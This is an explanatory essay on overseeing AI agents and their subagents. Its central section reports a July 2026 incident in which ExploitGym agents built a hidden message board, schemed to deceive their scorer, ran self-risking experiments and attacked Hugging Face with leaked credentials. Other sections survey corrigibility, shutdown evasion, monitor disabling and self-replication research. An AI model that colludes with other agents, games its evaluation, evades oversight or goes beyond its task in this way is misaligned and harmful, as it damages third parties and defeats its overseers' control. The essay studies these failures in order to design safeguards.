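
Current systems support both sides. Moonshot trained its orchestrator to choose its own course of action because that worked better, as Branwen would have predicted. But its subagents ran on fixed weights and ended after their tasks, which is closer to Drexler's services. Tactics are also harder to separate from strategy than Drexler suggests. The insurance firm let its orchestrator make small decisions for three days because nobody wanted to approve each one, and some of them, such as how to divide the program into modules, shaped all the work that followed.

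### Is a lasting agent easier to hold to account?

Some people who work on AI safety see advantages in persistence. If an agent keeps its own memory, its supervisors can inspect it, and what the agent chooses to remember may reveal more about its aims than what it says. A persistent agent can also make commitments, because it will still be there to face the consequences of breaking them. An employee who breaks a promise can lose pay, a reputation or a job, but a subagent that ends in forty minutes won't face any later penalty. Similarly, if a developer offered an agent a future benefit for admitting to a fault, the offer would give the agent a reason to admit it only if the agent expected to be around to receive the benefit, or cared about something else that would still exist to benefit.

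The usual worry about long-running agents is situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is, who is watching it and how. An agent that works in the same place for months can learn which actions its monitors notice. It also accumulates experiences that no test before release could have reproduced, so after a hundred days its developers may know much less about it than they did at the start.

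Supervisors can get most of the benefit of a track record without keeping an agent running, since the harness can store every transcript. If short-lived instances all start from the same weights and similar contexts, a clean record over thousands of runs is good evidence about the next run, provided the model couldn't tell when people were checking. A long-running agent's past behavior is weaker evidence about its future behavior, because its memory changes as it runs.

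Commitments are harder to replace, but they are worth little if people can't tell what the agent values, and at present people mostly can't. A long-running design therefore looks riskier for an agent with unverified goals. The worst arrangement may be many brief instances with a shared memory, because they can learn about the monitors just as a long-running agent does, but there is no individual agent to hold to a promise.

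### When bounded tasks would help

Bounded tasks would make a system safer if its parts had no channel for coordinating, had no goals beyond their tasks, and had their work checked independently, and if people decided what happened next. A time limit provides none of these safeguards, and each has drawbacks.

Without shared channels, the twenty subagents in the billing project couldn't leave notes for one another. Each would send its report to the orchestrator or to a person, who would pass on only what the others needed. Subagent seven's discovery about rounding would reach the tax module only if somebody recognized its importance.

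The hardest condition to confirm is that the agent has no wider goals. Drexler would meet it through training and Cohen through the way the agent's reward works, but developers who use a general-purpose model have to rely on tests of its behaviour. For example, they could check whether instances that have finished their work try to start new instances.

A useful check needs a different model from the one that did the work. That model needs instructions to look for omissions and more context than Ought's judges had, including the project's full rules. A checker that reads everything is closer to a second long-running agent than to a small, cheap task, though it has no permission to change anything.

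Leaving the next step to people matters because bounded tasks can add up to an unbounded one. If each subagent's report automatically triggers the next handoff, the system may keep pursuing the firm's old goal for months, even though no part runs for more than forty minutes. Drexler's own report lists the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

People can't approve everything in a system that starts thousands of subagents a day, and if they tried, they would soon approve handoffs without reading them. They could instead make only the decisions that widen the job, such as extending its deadline, giving it a new key or adding a task that wasn't in the original plan. In the billing project, that might mean two or three decisions in three days, few enough for somebody to think about each one.

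## What happened when about 1,200 separately run agents found one another?

Bounded tasks are safer if the agents doing them have no way to coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

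*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents had organized themselves, using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of their main message board. Two of the researchers were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, under an agreement that limited them to seven questions and mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted the sizes of the agents' budgets, so it is unclear exactly how long each agent could have run.

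The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Separate runs, many with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program and a description of one flaw in it, and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

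Most of these agents were therefore copies of one model, but they weren't subagents. OpenAI had started them in parallel, each with its own task and budget, and no orchestrator connected them. Some had budgets large enough to run for days, while others were close to the end of their runs when they joined in. Because the incident involved separate instances with mixed lifespans, it doesn't show how a group made up only of short-lived subagents would behave.

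By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited through the flaw the task specifies. The designers didn't mean to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. An agent with an impossible task tended to search widely for a way to cheat, and one of the few things it could reach was an internal service that supplied software packages. All the agents shared that service, and some noticed traces of the others there.

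Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the service to leave a message asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and worked out how to reply. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents on the board knew how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But many had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because the evidence was in its transcript.

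As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Several days of work by hundreds of agents was based on this mistake. It spread partly through the board, where agents repeated the claim in notes for newcomers.

### How the work passed from one agent to another

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder "my predecessor" and used the file to avoid repeating an inspection the founder had finished.

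The founder had a small budget and handed the project to an agent that could pursue it for longer, much as an orchestrator near its context limit hands over to a fresh one. Neither agent had started the other, though, and nobody had designed the procedure. The founder handed over before its budget ran out and was still testing other agents' findings later that day.

The successor decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, mostly about deceiving the scorer, and accounted for roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. Agents that discovered they had the same task also formed teams with their "exact duplicates".

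The board let a team carry on when a member disappeared. One team had a shared file that only one agent was supposed to update. When the file vanished and that agent stopped answering, a teammate tested its own copy, looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it restored the file. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

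Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for any of them to answer. Agents also ignored requests to hold off and overwrote one another's work.

Some agents also began to back up their notes on the board, because their workspaces sometimes reset mid-run and erased their recent activity. After one reset, an agent found messages there that it didn't remember sending.

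Habits spread through the board too. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. A group of agents that rediscovered the board after that date adopted signing from the earlier group.

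### Experiments that could end a run

An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer treated that answer. One agent realized that, before submitting, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer started. Other agents might then learn something from the report, although the agent that left the program would not.

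Such a program could interfere with the scoring and make the agent fail. Wijk and colleagues call this a *self-risking experiment*, in which an agent risks its own task or run to produce information for the others. The successor assigned several longer-running agents to organize these experiments and recruit volunteers, mainly among agents with little budget left. The recruiters could be insistent. One told an agent that it was already poisoned, so it had nothing to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others.

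Several experiments ended runs early. In one of the first, an agent agreed to try to force a reset of its workspace and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Within about ten minutes, other agents had declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

On another occasion, an agent called off an experiment because all the volunteers had gone silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the experiment was called off, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours, but didn't have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

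Some agents were reluctant. One promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours, and seems to have given in after a recruiter told it to honour its commitment. Another had a very large budget left and worried about throwing away its chance, but decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that invented the reporting programs removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged that the experiment would tell the others little and might make it fail.

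An agent needs to care only a little about others to volunteer. Suppose it thinks it has a 2% chance of passing if it carries on and no chance if it volunteers, and the experiment would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. Volunteering loses 0.02 expected passes for itself and gains 2 for the others. The agent will volunteer if it values another agent's success more than 1% as much as its own. If its own chance of passing were 50%, that threshold would be 25%. Being poisoned or nearly out of budget made the rest of an agent's run seem almost worthless by its own standards.

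Shulman predicted that copies willing to be deleted for a shared aim could act as a superorganism. These volunteers come closer to that than a subagent that simply ends when its work is done. But the recruiters had to argue with them, appealing to what each agent still stood to lose, and Shulman's copies would hardly have cared about that.

### Why agents joined the attack, and what a few refused to do

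The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c discovered that valid Hugging Face credentials were publicly visible online, and it shared them with the other agents on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

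Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs, in private datasets | 89 |
| Credentials and computers that the group could use | 66 |
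| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These classifications, which nobody checked in detail, suggest that most agents still had their own tasks in mind when they joined, and that fewer joined to help the group. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. Once they had joined, though, agents freely shared what they found, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the general work to others to concentrate on their own tasks.

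These reasons are all about protecting the chance of passing, for the agents themselves or for others, rather than staying in operation. The agents treated a run as expendable once it could no longer pass. They also urged their peers to take risks that could end the peers' runs, whereas models in the peer-preservation tests protected other models from shutdown.

Training may explain some of the cooperation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. An agent with that training might treat an assignment on the board as a legitimate instruction. Models with different training might behave differently, but the GPT-5.6 Sol agents were too small a part of the group to show whether they would. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

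The agents generally knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Agents rarely refused. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against anything that would restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

In a third case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the others on the board to consent or veto. 38148c, which had opened the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the polite but deceptive email as social engineering, and the other agent dropped the idea. The veto worked because that agent accepted the board as an authority, which is also how assignments to attack the company spread.

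No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. When one agent saw a private key in some logs and wanted urgent action, it appealed to the board.

### Did the group achieve more than one long-lived agent could?

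Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level" probably couldn't have reached alone. These milestones include getting information about how the scorer ran and finding working methods for tampering with transcripts.

They qualify this judgement heavily. As of 13 July, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. It is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped rather than distracted. No single agent attempted the same project for comparison. As in the comparisons of agent teams, part of the group's advantage may come from 1,200 agents having far more computing power than one would.

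The self-risking experiments are stronger evidence, because a lone agent couldn't have done them even with a bigger budget. An agent that ends when it submits can't read the report its program sends afterwards, however long it has been running. It also can't try an action that may destroy its workspace and then learn from the result. A group can do both if some members survive and there is somewhere to record what happened.

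The group therefore depended on having members with different lifespans. Agents with large budgets kept track of projects, assigned work and recruited volunteers, and agents with little time left took the risks. A single persistent agent would have had no expendable volunteers. In a group of only very brief instances, no one could have organized the others for long unless the group kept all its plans on the board.

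### What happened when the runs ended

By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about Hugging Face. One agent had run its own commands on the company's servers, and several others were coordinating separate parts of the attack.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an unidentified outside process probably killed the agents, because none had been discussing a time when many budgets would run out together.

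Activity then fell sharply, even though the board still held the credentials, tools and findings, and the remaining agents could read them. This suggests that the running instances mattered, and that a good written record wasn't enough to keep the attack going at the same pace.

But the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer. The founder's successor had hoped Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, but seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection. Because the sudden loss of so many agents came at about the same time as the lack of results, nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

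The group also had no way to replace its members. It had grown on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more batches of agents and some of them found the board. An orchestrator that could start its own subagents wouldn't have had to rely on chance to replace them.

Even so, the group stayed together. On 13 July a different agent was coordinating much of the work, including the adoption of signed messages. The remaining agents went back to the package service that hosted the board and gained administrator access to it.

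### Erasing the board was not enough

Agents had used a message board before this one. OpenAI traces the practice to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigating an alert connected it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh installation on 6 July, which erased every message on the board.

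The tests resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were communicating through the new installation. That night the founder started what became the main board, apparently without knowing that the others had already begun communicating.

The old messages were gone, so something else must have led the agents to do this again. OpenAI says it trained the internal model while an earlier board existed, so training may have left the habit in the weights. Alternatively, instances of one model may tend to have the same idea when they have similar impossible tasks and the same shared service. On either explanation, a new set of instances could rebuild the channel without the old messages. Wijk and colleagues couldn't investigate how the behaviour arose, because that was outside their agreement with OpenAI.

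On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents didn't share the earlier agents' weights or context, but the files were enough. As with the stolen tokens that worried Anthropic, the keys still worked after the earlier sessions had ended.

An alert that day led OpenAI to the wider problem, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The company stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. It disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of internal models and locked away the weights. Six days later, it found another version still in use and shut that down too.

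## Do limits on an agent carry over to the agents it creates?

OpenAI had launched every agent in the July incident, but when agents can start others, people also have to control agents that no person launched. Suppose a firm tells an agent to use no more than an hour of computing time. If that agent can start a second one without the same limit, the job can continue for days even though the first agent obeyed its instruction. Researchers call this the subagent problem.

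### Why a limit on one agent may not be enough

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a goal that would make an agent do five things:

- shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button;
- do nothing to prevent the press;
- do nothing to cause the press;
- create subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown too;
- otherwise pursue its ordinary task.

They knew of no goal that met all five conditions. Thorstad's analysis of shutdown covers a narrower problem and leaves out the condition on subagents.

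Soares and colleagues thought it was generally unsatisfactory to correct an agent's behavior with penalties, such as one for creating anything without a shutdown button. If an agent has a reason to deceive its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Likewise, if an agent wants to create an unstoppable subagent, a penalty for doing so would lead it to look for something that falls just outside the definition of a subagent.

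Stuart Armstrong, one of their co-authors, took up the definition in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). He thought that people could easily install an off switch and give an agent a reason to let them use it. But he thought turning off the original agent would achieve little once it had created others. Limits on energy or computing time have the same weakness. An agent confined to one computer could stay there and arrange for an unconfined copy of itself to be made.

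Armstrong doubted that anyone could say exactly what a subagent is. It might be a company the agent sets up, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. In *Tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* (2016), he tried a definition based on how much thinking the agent hands over. In his example, a paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, and the agent must send a robot to open a door before the right one is announced. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. One that listens to the announcement and opens the right door always succeeds, so it's doing part of the agent's job. Armstrong suspected that this definition wouldn't be enough on its own.

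The definition is usually easier for language-model agents because the harness handles an orchestrator's requests for subagents and can count, record or refuse them. Armstrong's difficulty still applies when the agent uses other means, such as writing a script that calls a model every night or leaving a note that a later instance takes as an assignment.

### A stoppable agent that builds unstoppable ones

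Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* shows how a remedy for one agent can make its subagents less safe. In its simulation, an agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If people press a button to end petrol production, the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car it makes afterward. An ordinary agent uses some of its capacity to lobby people to press the button later. Holtman's remedy adjusts the rewards so that the agent gains nothing by changing when people press it.

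He then lets the agent build a second production line, run by a subagent that makes ten petrol cars at every step. The agent can choose a subagent that stops when told to or one that never stops, at the same price. The ordinary agent chooses the one that stops, because it expects to lose points on petrol cars after the button is pressed. The corrected agent has no preference. The correction makes it indifferent to its own button by having it plan more or less as if nobody would ever press it, so a stop function in the subagent has no value to it.

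Holtman fixes this with a 10,000-point penalty that applies whenever the factory would score too badly if people pressed the button at that moment. After a press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 points a step, while the main line could earn only 10 from electric cars. Building the unstoppable line would therefore trigger the penalty, so the agent avoids it.

But the penalty still doesn't cover a subagent that builds only engines, because the rewards count complete cars. That subagent could keep making petrol engines long after people had decided to end petrol production. The insurance firm could make the same mistake if it penalized its orchestrator only for customer bills that change after a shutdown. The penalty wouldn't apply to a subagent that kept copying customer records, because copying them changes no bills.

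Holtman considers broader penalties, but they require a definition of "stopped" with few loopholes. Suppose the agent pays for a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars. The agent can end the payments after someone presses the stop button, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests that something like property rights could mark the boundary. Society could also make sure that parts for a stoppable subagent always cost less than those for an unstoppable one.

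Holtman assumes that the agent's own interest in being able to redirect its subagents is enough to meet the condition on subagents. His claim to meet all five conditions depends on that assumption.

### When would an agent give up control?

The value of a stop function to an orchestrator depends on how likely the orchestrator is to use it. Suppose the orchestrator changes its plans about once every three days, and a subagent it can't stop would then waste $100 of work. If the subagent runs for a day, the chance of a change during its run is about one in three, so a stop function is worth about $33. If it runs for forty minutes, the chance is below 1%, and the stop function is worth less than $1. If a stop function costs $5 to include, an orchestrator that considers only its own costs will include one only in the day-long subagent.

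Holtman's argument is therefore weakest for short-lived subagents. An orchestrator may reasonably decide that it can wait forty minutes, but the firm may not be able to, because a subagent can delete a database in much less time.

Some limits give an agent a reason to create subagents it can't control. Suppose the firm forbids its orchestrator from being able to change live customer records. The orchestrator breaks this rule if it creates a subagent that has access to the records and obeys its orders, because it can then change them through the subagent. If the subagent has access but ignores orders, the orchestrator still can't change the records, so it has technically kept the rule. The firm would much prefer the obedient subagent, since somebody could at least tell it to stop.

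A parent's control also disappears when the parent ends. If a subagent is the only one able to stop a helper it started, nobody can stop that helper once the subagent ends.

### Goals that are meant to pass to subagents

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to change almost any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown and other corrections. The developer first gives the agent a way to refuse corrections that takes no effort or resources, so it has no reason to spend either on preventing them, such as by disabling the shutdown button. The developer then rewards each action according to what that action would achieve if the agent refused all corrections, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

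Suppose the expected reward for subagent seven is 0.90 if it works on its module and refuses any shutdown. If it disables the button first, this falls to 0.88 because of the lost time. With a bonus of 0.01 for accepting shutdown, its options are worth:

| | Refuse shutdown | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the module | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Disable the button first | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The subagent does best by working on its module and accepting shutdown. It considers only the reward for its present action, and a shutdown doesn't reduce that reward because the subagent receives it before the shutdown takes effect.

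To extend this to subagents, Hudson also lets the agent refuse corrections on their behalf. Otherwise it would have a reason to avoid creating subagents that accept corrections. Hudson also adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible in the same way, larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so. The proof assumes that developers already know which actions would create such an agent, but this requires the definition that Armstrong couldn't find. Hudson suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss every subagent in the billing project, because the orchestrator starts them with a request and a page of text, without training anything.

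Hudson tested a simpler version on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this. When they had the ordinary goal of passing the tests and knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%, though they still cheated about nine times out of ten. The test covered only the models' own shutdown, so it doesn't show whether they would create subagents that also accepted shutdown.

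*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an agent's goals in a fixed order, with deferring to people first, then keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing useful work. Nayebi claims that for agents that create other agents, the chance of breaking a safety rule stays within a known bound if training reproduces these goals with only small errors and the agent plans nearly as well as it could.

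Even a low risk per agent can add up, though. If each of 1,000 subagents has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Nayebi also gives a reason to prefer short runs. If an attacker can change an agent in any way, no general procedure can determine whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible, just as none can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. Over a fixed period the question is computable, and Nayebi shows that an audit could be practical. For this to help with subagent seven, the audit would also have to cover everything the subagent starts, because a successor could keep running after the subagent's forty minutes are up.

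### What passes from parent to subagent in practice

Developers of today's language-model agents can't specify the agents' goals this precisely, so they rely on software and written instructions to limit subagents. The software usually passes on permissions, as when Claude Code gives a subagent its parent's settings. The parent mostly passes on rules as text in the handoff. Like the summaries in Chen's tests, a handoff may leave out a rule, and a subagent can't deliberately follow a rule it hasn't seen.

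The firm could therefore enforce as many of its rules as possible in software. It can protect the live customer database by giving the agents credentials that don't grant access to it. Permissions can't prevent a rounding mistake, but the harness could test every module and reject any that rounds differently from the old program. Both measures work even if all twenty handoffs leave out the rules.

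Each limit also has to apply to the whole group of agents instead of one run:

| Limit on the parent | How a subagent can get around it | A limit that covers both |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of computing time | It gets an hour of its own | Parent and subagents share the same hour |
| Stop after forty minutes | It starts at minute thirty-nine | One deadline for the whole group |
| No access to customer records | It gets a key with wider access | No subagent can have access that its parent lacks |
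| Stop when told to | The order never reaches it | Every instance needs regular permission to continue |

Making the agent and its subagents share one hour of computing time solves the problem in Armstrong's example, as long as the agent can't find another computer. The number of subagents and their goals don't matter, because each one uses up some of the same hour.

### Subagents that outlive their parents

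On Linux and similar operating systems, a program that keeps running after the program that started it has ended is called an orphan. A subagent can become an orphan if its orchestrator crashes, or if somebody stops the orchestrator and assumes that the subagents will stop too. It may go on editing files with the firm's key, with no orchestrator left to receive its report.

If the orchestrator is responsible for passing on a stop order, subagents that are still running after it has exited will never receive the order. It is more reliable for the harness to keep its own list of running instances and stop all of them, but the list won't include an instance that a subagent started without going through the harness.

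Holtman describes a safeguard for his main agent that would also suit subagents. An operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue. If the messages stop arriving, the agent treats this as a stop order. People can therefore stop an agent they can't reach by no longer sending the messages.

If every subagent needed a new message every five minutes to keep running, all of them, including any orphans, would stop within five minutes of the last message. The harness would have to check for the messages, since a subagent might ignore a missing one in order to finish its module. The firm's keys should expire on the same schedule, so that an instance that escapes the check soon loses access. However, a brief network failure could stop the whole billing project, and the firm would then need a safe way to resume it.

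### How many agents does a spawning cap allow?

Claude Code's limit of five levels prevents an endless chain in which each subagent starts the next, but it doesn't by itself do much to limit the total number of subagents. Five levels allow 62 subagents if every agent can start two others, and about 3.4 million if every agent can start twenty. A firm would run out of money long before reaching that number, but it would be better to set a limit on the total in advance.

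A depth limit also applies only to agents that the harness tracks as descendants. If a subagent schedules a job that starts a new session every night, each session may count as a new top-level agent with its own five-level limit.

Ordinary software can also decide when to delegate. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for small language models that scores each request from 0 to 10 before any agent starts work. The score depends on the request's length, the number of things it asks for, the range of subjects, the tools it needs and the depth of reasoning. The framework gives low-scoring requests to a single agent and splits up the rest. The scoring is crude, since it treats "list" as a sign of an easy request and "design" as a sign of a very hard one, but its decisions are predictable.

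The framework's server can also enforce a daily budget, which is a useful backstop because it limits the total however the work is divided. It applies equally to useful and useless subagents, so a firm that sets it too high will still pay for a lot of waste.

### Which instance did this, and who allowed it?

Suppose the firm finds a rounding mistake in August, and its records show only that someone used the project's key to make the change. The orchestrator and all twenty subagents had that key, so the firm can't tell which of them made the change, what instructions it had, or whether it is still running.

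*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that people may have to stop an agent's subagents as well as the agent itself, and that people lack methods for detecting when an agent has created a subagent. An agent might create one by calling a copy of itself through a model provider, or by training or programming a different agent. Each new agent can also malfunction or be attacked separately.

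"Visibility into AI Agents" examines three ways to make agents easier to track. An identifier would tell a service which agent it is dealing with, monitoring would check the agent's actions as they happen, and activity logs would let people investigate later. For subagent seven, a useful identifier would record that the orchestrator started it on Monday at 10:00 on behalf of the billing manager, with permission to change the late-fee module until 10:40. The model's name wouldn't be enough, because instances of the same model can have different tools and instructions.

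A single company may not have the whole record. The company that serves the agent can generally see everything it produces, but the company that hosts the firm's code sees only the requests that reach it. If the orchestrator starts a subagent on another company's model, the two agents' records may be hard to link unless both companies record the same identifier. Chan and colleagues also consider people who run agents outside the large services, where the companies that supply the computers may be the only ones able to monitor the agents.

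These records would reveal a lot about the people who use agents and could give more power to the companies that hold the records. Chan and colleagues therefore call for more study of the measures and don't recommend adopting them immediately.

Identifying an agent also doesn't establish that anyone authorized what it did. The agents in the July incident signed their messages to one another, which could confirm who sent an assignment but not that OpenAI had approved it. A record of authority has to lead back to a person entitled to give the permission. If subagent seven starts a helper, the helper's record should lead back through subagent seven and the orchestrator to the billing manager.

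Short runs make logs more important and monitoring harder. If an alert takes an hour to reach someone, the subagent has already ended, and that person can only investigate what it did and look for anything it started.

### Can an agent copy itself without permission?

If an agent copied itself to outside computers, the copy would run without the harness, so the harness's caps and record-keeping would no longer apply. The agent would need the weights, somewhere to run them, and a way to keep paying for it without being noticed, though it wouldn't have to meet von Neumann's requirements for building a copy from raw parts.

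In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, this fell to 9 groups. The models could rent cloud computers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication. In December 2025, it reported success rates above 60% for two newer models. It hadn't seen any model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

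Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that agents based on two open-weight models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. However, the researchers had told the agents to replicate, and the agents already had the weights and permission to run programs. Copying files and starting a program on a computer one already controls is ordinary technical work, and it doesn't show that an agent could get out of a secured system or survive outside it.

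*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined a problem that a firm is more likely to encounter, which is agents creating more copies than they need. It tested 21 models on realistic jobs, such as keeping a service running as demand changed, and more than half exceeded its threshold for risk. The agents' jobs gave them the ability to create copies, so a cap on the total number would have contained most of the damage.

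An agent that passes the separate tests might still fail to complete the whole process. If it had to get through five stages and had a 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 8% of the time. Its chances would be higher if it could retry failed stages, and lower if a failure alerted somebody. Real companies also watch for stolen payment details and unusual transfers of data, and a large model needs expensive hardware for as long as it runs. These are reasons to doubt that the tested models could have survived for long, but models have improved a lot since then.

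An agent could avoid some of these difficulties by using a stolen API key to call the model where it already runs. It would need very little hardware and no copy of the weights. But it would depend on the provider, which could cancel the key and stop every instance using it.

### Is it easier to stop agents that end by themselves?

Short runs make a group of agents easier to stop if the agents don't replace themselves. Suppose 1,000 instances each run for forty minutes, and each starts an average of R new ones before it ends. If R is 0.5, only about one instance will be running after ten rounds, or less than seven hours. If R is 1, the group stays at about 1,000 indefinitely, even though no instance exceeds its time limit. If R is 1.1, there will be about 31,000 instances after a day.

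People can shrink such a group by stopping individual instances only if they catch more than 1 − 1/R of them before those instances start successors. That means more than half if R is 2, and more than 95% if R is 20. They would have to repeat this every forty minutes, whereas they have to find a single long-running agent only once.

People can avoid that search if they control how new instances start. Once they block all new ones, R is zero, and the whole group ends within forty minutes, including any instances that nobody knew about. Blocking new instances would not stop an agent that had three days left to run. To block them, the insurance firm would have to suspend its account with the model provider, remove any scheduled jobs, and be sure that none of its agents had found another account.
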